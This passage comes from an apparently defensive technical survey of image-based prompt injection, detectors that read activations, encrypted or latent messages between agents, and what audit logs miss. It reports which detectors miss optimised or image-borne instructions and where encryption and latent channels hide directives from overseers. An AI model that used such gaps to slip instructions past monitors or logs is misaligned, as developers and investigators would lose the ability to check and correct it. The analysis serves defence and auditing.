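where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The radius measures the whole change to the image, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. With values scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues extended this method from classifiers to models that write text. A second model sorts the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the votes are counted by class. They tested it on LLaVA 1.6 with harmful requests and images, using noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. For one request they could not certify anything, because the model gave mostly harmful answers to the noisy images.

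The size of the guarantee depends on the number of copies, because a host can only estimate $p$. Even if 10,000 copies all gave the same answer, the host could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ was at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image, would alter each value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

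This radius is very small, since the smallest changes that Zhang and colleagues tested under the same measure had a size of 6. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, images whose values were changed by at most one or two steps never made the model produce the fixed sentence or answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. A certificate of this size would therefore mostly rule out changes that were already too small to carry such instructions. Adding more noise would increase the radius, but noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range already obscures much of a picture.

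Certification is also slow. On four A100 graphics processors, Seferis and colleagues needed about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. The radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000.

The guarantee protects a known good image against small changes. If a stranger supplies the whole picture, there may be no good original similar to it, and the certificate shows only that similar pictures lead to the same decision. The guarantee also depends on how answers are grouped into classes. Seferis and colleagues propose grouping them by meaning for general use, but an answer in Spanish can mean the same as one in English, so the vote might miss a change of language. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certification suits individual components such as image encoders, and that certifying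 how a whole model follows instructions remains difficult.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate guarantees for text and images do not add up to a guarantee for both. Suppose a safety filter checks noisy copies of a request and blocks the request if it flags more than 50% of them. Changing either the text or the image might lower the flagged share from 90% to 65%, so the filter would still block the request. Making both changes could lower the share to 40%, and the request would get through. The paper derives a single certificate that covers a limited number of changed tokens and a limited change to the image at the same time.

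### Detectors that read activations

Image and text vectors pass through the same layers of the language model, so a single detector placed there could in principle check for typed, drawn and optimised instructions. The detector needs access to the model's activations, so only the host can run it on that model.

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues built, stores activations from about 65,000 harmless and malicious examples, including both text and images. For a new input, it takes the activation at the last position in each of several layers and finds the $k$ most similar stored examples. Its score is the share of these that are malicious, averaged over the layers:

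$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest in layer } l}{k}.$$

If $k$ is 5 and the input has four, five and three malicious neighbours at three layers, the score is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector would flag the input before the model generated any text.

The table compares SALLIE on three small open models with other detectors. All figures are percentages.

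| Detector | Text injections missed | Image injections missed | False alarms on text | False alarms on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 67 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| JailGuard | 80 | 44 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 1 | 23 | 0 | 0.2 |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 32 | 0 | 0.5 | 11 |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 76 | 59 | 0.2 | 0 |

SALLIE's results depended heavily on the model and the source of the attacks. On Gemma 3, it missed 1% of the image injections from one benchmark and all 140 from another. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that gave at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data, but on Phi-3.5 the false alarm rate for new images was 11%. With other settings on the same model, SALLIE raised no false alarms on images and missed almost no attacks. A host could not know in advance which result to expect on its own traffic.

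SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds to check a text of 1,000 tokens, and longer to check images in most configurations. JailGuard took about 13 seconds per input because it makes the model answer eight times.

The image attacks in this comparison all consisted of visible words, so the results do not show whether SALLIE could detect a wordless optimised image. *VLMShield* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its detector missed 2.13% of one set of image jailbreaks, and the ones it missed had pixel changes below 2/255. But jailbreaks involve requests for harmful content, which a detector may recognise. It would not have that clue with an image that only makes a model answer in Spanish or praise an investment.

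### Whether detectors trained on text work on images

Because the layers are shared, a detector trained on typed instructions might also recognise instructions in images. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 recorded web tasks. They added an instruction to one step of each task, placing it in a screenshot banner, the page's text or a tool's output, and trained simple classifiers on the model's activations. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance.

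A classifier trained on both kinds of text injection had an AUC of 0.512 on the banners, no better than guessing. One trained on banners reached 0.998 on new banners, a nearly perfect score. Li and colleagues then replaced the malicious text with other content but kept the banner's position and design.

| Content of the banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC of malicious banners against this banner |
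|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The classifier reacted to gibberish as strongly as to a malicious instruction, so it had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it. It tended to score malicious instructions above harmless ones, so it may also have been somewhat sensitive to meaning, but the test set had only 20 attacked steps and five harmless instructions, too few to be sure. A fair test on optimised images would need a similar control, such as ordinary photographs with equally large random changes. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) raises the same concern about earlier studies, which commonly report a classifier's accuracy without showing that it doesn't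 depend on low-level properties of the image.

Research on harmful content helps explain why transfer fails. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found that layers 9 to 20 of Llama 3.2 11B Vision responded differently to harmful and harmless text, but showed no clear difference between harmful and harmless images. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), directions extracted from activations on harmful text made two models more likely to refuse risky combinations of image and text. The models could therefore refuse such inputs, but often did not without these directions.

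Transfer can work better when a detector learns from several kinds of input. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a safety model that did about as well on audio without audio in its training as with it. The scores were only 65.1 and 64.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. These three studies concern harmful content, so they are indirect evidence about detecting instructions, which can be harmless in themselves and still come from the wrong person.

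### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a share $t$ of attacks and a share $f$ of harmless inputs, the probability that a flagged input is an attack is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{t\pi}{t\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a company's agents read a million images a day and 100 of them carry injected instructions. At the rates Azov and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 mini, the detector would catch 77 attacks and flag about 2,000 harmless images, so about one alarm in 27 would be real. SALLIE on Phi-3.5, at its 11% false-alarm rate, would catch all 100 attacks but flag about 110,000 harmless images, so about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

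Errors also accumulate when a page contains several items to check. The combined text filter that Liu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 2.48% of comments and issue reports. Their pages had 6.7 such items on average, so if errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a page is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 0.155.$$

An agent that read ten such pages for one task would then encounter at least one false alarm 81% of the time. If the host stopped the agent at every alarm, few of these tasks would finish.

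Published false-alarm rates may also be too low. *MPIDetector* (2026) notes that existing datasets typically contain attacks but no harmless requests, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. For images, it adds 72 complex harmless examples and 1,000 pictures from Yoga-82, a collection of yoga poses. Yoga pictures are probably much easier to recognize as harmless than web pages full of buttons and notices. One detector that Liu and colleagues trained flagged 0.4% of harmless pictures taken from web pages, but 12% of harmless screenshots.

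### Limiting what a model can do

A host can reduce the harm from an instruction without detecting it. Bailey and colleagues point out that when software turns an assistant's text into actions, untrusted data that controls the text also controls the actions. One of their images made LLaVA write a command to send an email. That command has no effect if the software refuses to send email after the assistant has read an image from a stranger.

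Such a rule depends on where the input came from, so it works equally well for typed words, optimised pixels and sounds. Delattre and colleagues mention one such approach, capability-based control, in which an agent can take only the actions it has explicit permission to take. If a user asks for a summary of a web page, the host can let the agent read that page but deny it access to email, files and payments.

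This restriction makes an agent less useful, because many tasks require it to read something untrusted and then act on it. An agent that pays an emailed invoice, for example, has to take the amount from the email. The host could let the user set the payee and a maximum amount beforehand, or ask the user to approve the payment, though people may approve routine requests without reading them closely.

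Limits on a model's actions also don't stop an image from changing its answer. Zhang and colleagues optimised images to make a model promote an investment or give a political slant. These images needed no tools, since the harm would come from what the user believed afterwards. A host could tell the user which outside images the model had seen, but the user would still have to judge the answer.

### Accepting prefixes and caches only from known sources

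A host can be much stricter about the sources of soft prompts, learned prefixes and stored caches than about the sources of images. Agents have to read images from strangers to be useful on the web, but they seldom need vectors from strangers. A host can therefore refuse embeddings and caches from clients by default, and load only files it made itself or received from a supplier it trusts.

Digital signatures can enforce this rule. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single number, and signs it with a secret key. The host checks the signature before loading the file. It should also check which model the file was made for, because a prefix trained for one version may behave differently on another. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the vectors do only what the supplier claims. The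 imagined company could still sign its biased soft prompt for job applications.

An ordinary cache allows a stronger check. If a supplier claims that a cache came from a particular written prompt, the host can run that prompt through the same model and compare the keys and values, allowing for small rounding differences. If they match, the cache contains the prompt and nothing else. A trained prefix or a Cartridge is produced by training, so the host has no prompt to run. The host could repeat the training from the supplier's data and settings, but small differences in computation may lead to different vectors with similar behaviour. A mismatch would therefore prove little, and the host would have to rely on the supplier and on tests of what the model does.

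## Logs, published prompts and audits when directives are not readable

People outside the company that hosts a model mostly learn about its instructions by reading them. Users read published system prompts, developers read logs, and investigators read whatever records they can get after an incident. Some logs already contain directives that the logs' owners cannot read, although so far the usual reason is encryption, not learned vectors.

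### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude chat models since August 2024. In *26th August 2024*, Willison (2024) welcomed them as a kind of documentation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and none of these prompts apply when developers use Claude through its programming interface (API).

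Published prompts are good evidence of what a company asked for, but they only weakly support the claim that it asked for nothing else. If a company added a soft prompt to its published text or distilled an instruction into the weights, the published text would be accurate but incomplete, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing. A reader could send the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with those in the app, but a difference could also come from an unpublished written version.

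### Conversation logs

A full log shows much more than the user typed. For *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, 0xkato typed only "Reply with pong" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and captured the request it sent. The request was about 9,400 tokens long, including 25 for the user's message, 3,729 for OpenAI's main instructions and 3,942 for descriptions of tools. If OpenAI had stored its main instructions as a learned prefix on its servers, the captured request would not have contained them.

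Logs that keep only text also omit images, so in the earlier example of an image from a Discord user, the log would show an agent overwriting a file for no apparent reason. Keeping the uploaded image may not be enough if software resized it before the model received it.

### Encrypted instructions between agents

Codex can split a task among subagents, which receive instructions from a main agent. In June 2026 OpenAI began encrypting these instructions. The session history now shows an unreadable string in place of the task description, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The article reports that the change affects GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not the smallest version, Luna, which still sends readable messages.

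Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, objected in a bug report that the change removes the "readable task audit trail" (Remizov, 2026, *Regression*). If a subagent deletes the wrong files, a developer can see the deletion but cannot check whether the main agent asked for it. Remizov proposed that OpenAI keep the encrypted delivery and save a readable copy on the developer's machine.

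Encryption may also matter for legal record-keeping. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, a post on a blog about Codex, Vaughan (2026) compares the tool's local logs with the requirements of the EU AI Act. Vaughan, writing as a practitioner rather than a regulator, concludes that the logs contain timestamps and can meet a six-month minimum for retention, but do not document the full chain from input to output. Vaughan reports that OpenAI had not officially answered the bug report by late July. The Decoder suggests that the company may want to stop competitors from training on the messages, or to avoid storing plain text on its servers.

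The hidden instructions are almost certainly ordinary text, since Luna sends the same kind of message unencrypted. OpenAI's API reference also describes content exchanged between agents as either plaintext or encrypted. As Vaughan points out, OpenAI can decrypt the messages, so only the developer cannot read them.

Learned vectors would leave a similar gap in the log even without encryption. Remizov's remedy would not work for them, because there might be no original text to copy. The closest substitute would be a verbalisation, which may be incomplete.

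### Compacted conversations

When a long conversation nears a model's input limit, software can condense the earlier part, a step called compaction. OpenAI's API returns the result as an encrypted item, which its documentation describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer's program sends this item back with the next request. Users often do not choose when compaction happens. In coding sessions collected by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, the tool itself started 82.5% of compactions in Codex and 67% in Claude.

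The encrypted item can contain directives. If a developer gives the model a new tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction saves the tool's description inside the item, and the model can keep using it. Developers can keep their own copies of what they sent earlier, but they cannot check what compaction preserved, dropped or reworded. Agents may also compact the same history many times, and a rule from the start of a session could disappear without anyone noticing. Colaco and Lahjouji found that researchers have almost never measured the effects of repeated compaction.

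OpenAI does not say outright whether the item contains text or vectors. Its documentation refers to a "summary" that the model produces using settings for reasoning effort and output format, which suggests that the model writes text. ExOpenAI, a software library for the API, also describes the field as the encrypted content of a summary. However, OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* describes the item as preserving the model's "latent understanding", which could mean vectors.

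The item's maximum size doesn't show whether it holds encrypted text or vectors. ExOpenAI gives a limit of about 10.5 million characters, far too small for the full KV cache of a long conversation, which can exceed a gigabyte. But a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 11,000 characters in the usual text encoding, so more than 900 such vectors would fit. Encrypted text is still the likelier explanation. Compaction doesn't require an unreadable format. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that with other companies' models, Codex prompts the model for a plain-text summary that the developer can inspect.

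OpenAI and Anthropic also encrypt the private reasoning that their models produce before answering. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a blog post by a cryptographer, explains that the companies' servers may keep nothing between requests, so the developer's program has to store the encrypted reasoning and send it back. The post's experiments indicate that the returned blocks can influence what a model writes next. A developer's log can therefore contain blocks that affect an answer but that only the provider can read. The provider could decrypt them in an investigation, but a soft prompt cannot be decrypted into sentences.

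### Models that exchange caches instead of text

Some researchers have removed the text from communication between models altogether. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced LatentMAS, in which one arrangement has four agents acting as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Instead of choosing a token at each step, the planner takes the vector $h_t$ from its last layer and feeds it back as its next input through a fixed matrix:

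$$e_{t+1} = h_t W_a.$$

After several dozen latent steps, the planner passes its whole KV cache to the critic, which then passes its own to the refiner. This works because a model generates only from its stored keys and values, according to *Agent Primitives* (2026). Only the solver writes text, so a text log would contain the question and the answer but neither the plan nor the criticism. The positions created by latent steps have no token number and exist only as vectors, according to *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026). Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that converts latent steps into readable text, although the conversion could leave things out.

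In this arrangement, LatentMAS was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single model, but only 2.8% more accurate than agents that exchanged text. The gain over text-based agents was 4.6% in an arrangement where specialists reported to a summariser. LatentMAS also used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than the text-based systems and ran about four times as fast.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to merge one model's cache into another's. Merging caches beat exchanging text by about 3% to 5% and was 2.5 times as fast on average. In one test with two very small models, it took 0.45 seconds per question instead of 1.6, mostly because the first model no longer had to write a message. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that a similar method outperformed text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 models when the receiving model had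 not seen the original input.

Better scores do not prove that the receiving model used the message's content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by swapping in a message generated for a different question. If $U$ is accuracy with the right message, with another question's message or with none, the gain divides into two parts:

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

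On a set of mathematics problems, latent messages raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by 15 percentage points. Messages taken from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on the content. *Draft-KV* (2026) found that swapping messages between problems barely changed accuracy in the systems it audited, but eliminated the gains from its own method.

*Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of 18 methods, concludes that direct exchange has no universal advantage over text. One obstacle is the size of the caches, which came to about 279 megabytes per question in the experiments in *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026). Sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection takes 2.2 seconds, which could cancel the time saved by not writing a message. The delay would be much shorter between processors in one data centre, so hosts running several agents side by side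 have the most reason to adopt the method.

Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) write in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* that agents in all deployed systems still communicate through text. Outsiders cannot verify this for every closed product, but it fits what developers can observe of Codex. Software for communicating without text already exists. Zou and colleagues loaded their caches through a standard interface in a popular open-source library, and vLLM lets hosts accept embeddings from clients.

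| Unreadable item | Why developers cannot read it | Who can | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to Codex subagents | Encryption | OpenAI | In use |
| Private reasoning returned by APIs | Encryption | The provider | In use |
| OpenAI's compacted conversations | Encryption, probably of text | OpenAI, if they are text | In use |
| Soft prompts and learned prefixes | No text exists | Nobody directly | Supported by some hosting software, rarely used |
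| Caches with latent steps | No text exists for those steps | Nobody directly | Research |

### Whether unreadable directives are a new problem

In their 2023 workshop paper, Bailey and colleagues argued that soft prompts could make deployed models vulnerable to malicious manipulation because nobody can interpret the prompts. One objection is that nobody can read a model's weights either, and weights influence behaviour far more than any prompt does. Developers test a model's behaviour before releasing it, and they could test a soft prompt the same way. Zhang and Emu's experiments show that testers can learn something about an unreadable message without decoding it.

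A host can test a fixed soft prompt once and reuse it across many requests. If it runs 1,000 test requests and then uses the prompt for a million real ones, testing adds 0.1% to the work. This weakens the common reply that developers test weights once, whereas a directive in the context can change with every request. Weights can change too, because developers update them and a host can switch between LoRA adapters from one request to the next.

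The case against relying on tests is much stronger for a cache that one agent creates for another, or for an image that a stranger supplies. The host may use such an input only once, so running 1,000 tests on each would take a thousand times as much work. Text prompts also change constantly and nobody tests each of them, but a program can search millions of messages for a phrase, and a person can read the relevant one after an incident. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), one drawback of latent channels is that bystanders can no longer follow the exchange.

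Testing can also miss rare behaviour, such as the bank recommendation in the earlier mortgage example. If a directive affects one request in 10,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing it. The same is true of behaviour hidden in weights. If the directive were in a written prompt, an auditor could find it by reading the prompt, without running a test that triggers it.

Written prompts also provide evidence of intent, which weights do not. If a shop's assistant misleads customers, its system prompt can show whether the shop asked for that or the model did it without being told to. If the shop used a soft prompt instead, investigators would have to examine the data and objective used to train it, or the written prompt it was meant to imitate. A company that discarded these would leave little evidence of what it had wanted. Weights already control a model's behavior in ways people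 cannot read, and unreadable directives would extend this problem to the prompt, which people have been able to inspect.

### What a record needs to reproduce a session

To rerun a session exactly, an investigator would need:

- the exact weights, including any adapters, and the tokenizer and template that turn messages into tokens
- every input as the model received it, including special tokens, resized images, processed audio and tool results
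- the full numbers in any soft prompt, prefix or cache, with their layers and positions
- the settings for choosing output tokens, including the random seed
- the software version, numerical precision and hardware, since small rounding differences can change a token and everything after it

*Beyond tokens* recommends that researchers report several of these, including model fingerprints, cache positions and hardware. An approximate copy of a cache may be useless. Deng, Liu and Zhu replaced a model's keys with the most similar ones it had produced in other contexts. The average cosine similarity was 0.83, but the model answered none of 200 questions correctly, compared with 66.5% with its original keys.

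Storage needs vary widely. A 32-vector soft prompt for Llama 3 8B takes about 260 kilobytes, and a host can save it once and record its fingerprint in each log. The caches in Brito and Baquero's experiments take 279 megabytes per question, so a million questions would require 279 terabytes. A host could instead save the original inputs and recompute the caches. This should also work for LatentMAS, whose latent steps involve no random choice, if the software and hardware give the same results.

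Reading a note stored beside a cache is not enough to audit the cache. Brito and Baquero had agents send short written statements with their caches, and a checker that read only the statements missed altered caches. They therefore attached a signed record linking each cache's fingerprint to the sender, session, model and written statement. Checks against this record accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones, but they cannot detect when a sender signs a harmful cache. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes watermarks for a similar purpose.

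Investigators with a complete record of a session could rerun it without a suspect vector, or with another in its place, and see whether the harmful action still occurred. This could show that the vector caused the action, even if they could not put its instruction into words. For closed models, only the provider could run this test, because nobody else has the weights.
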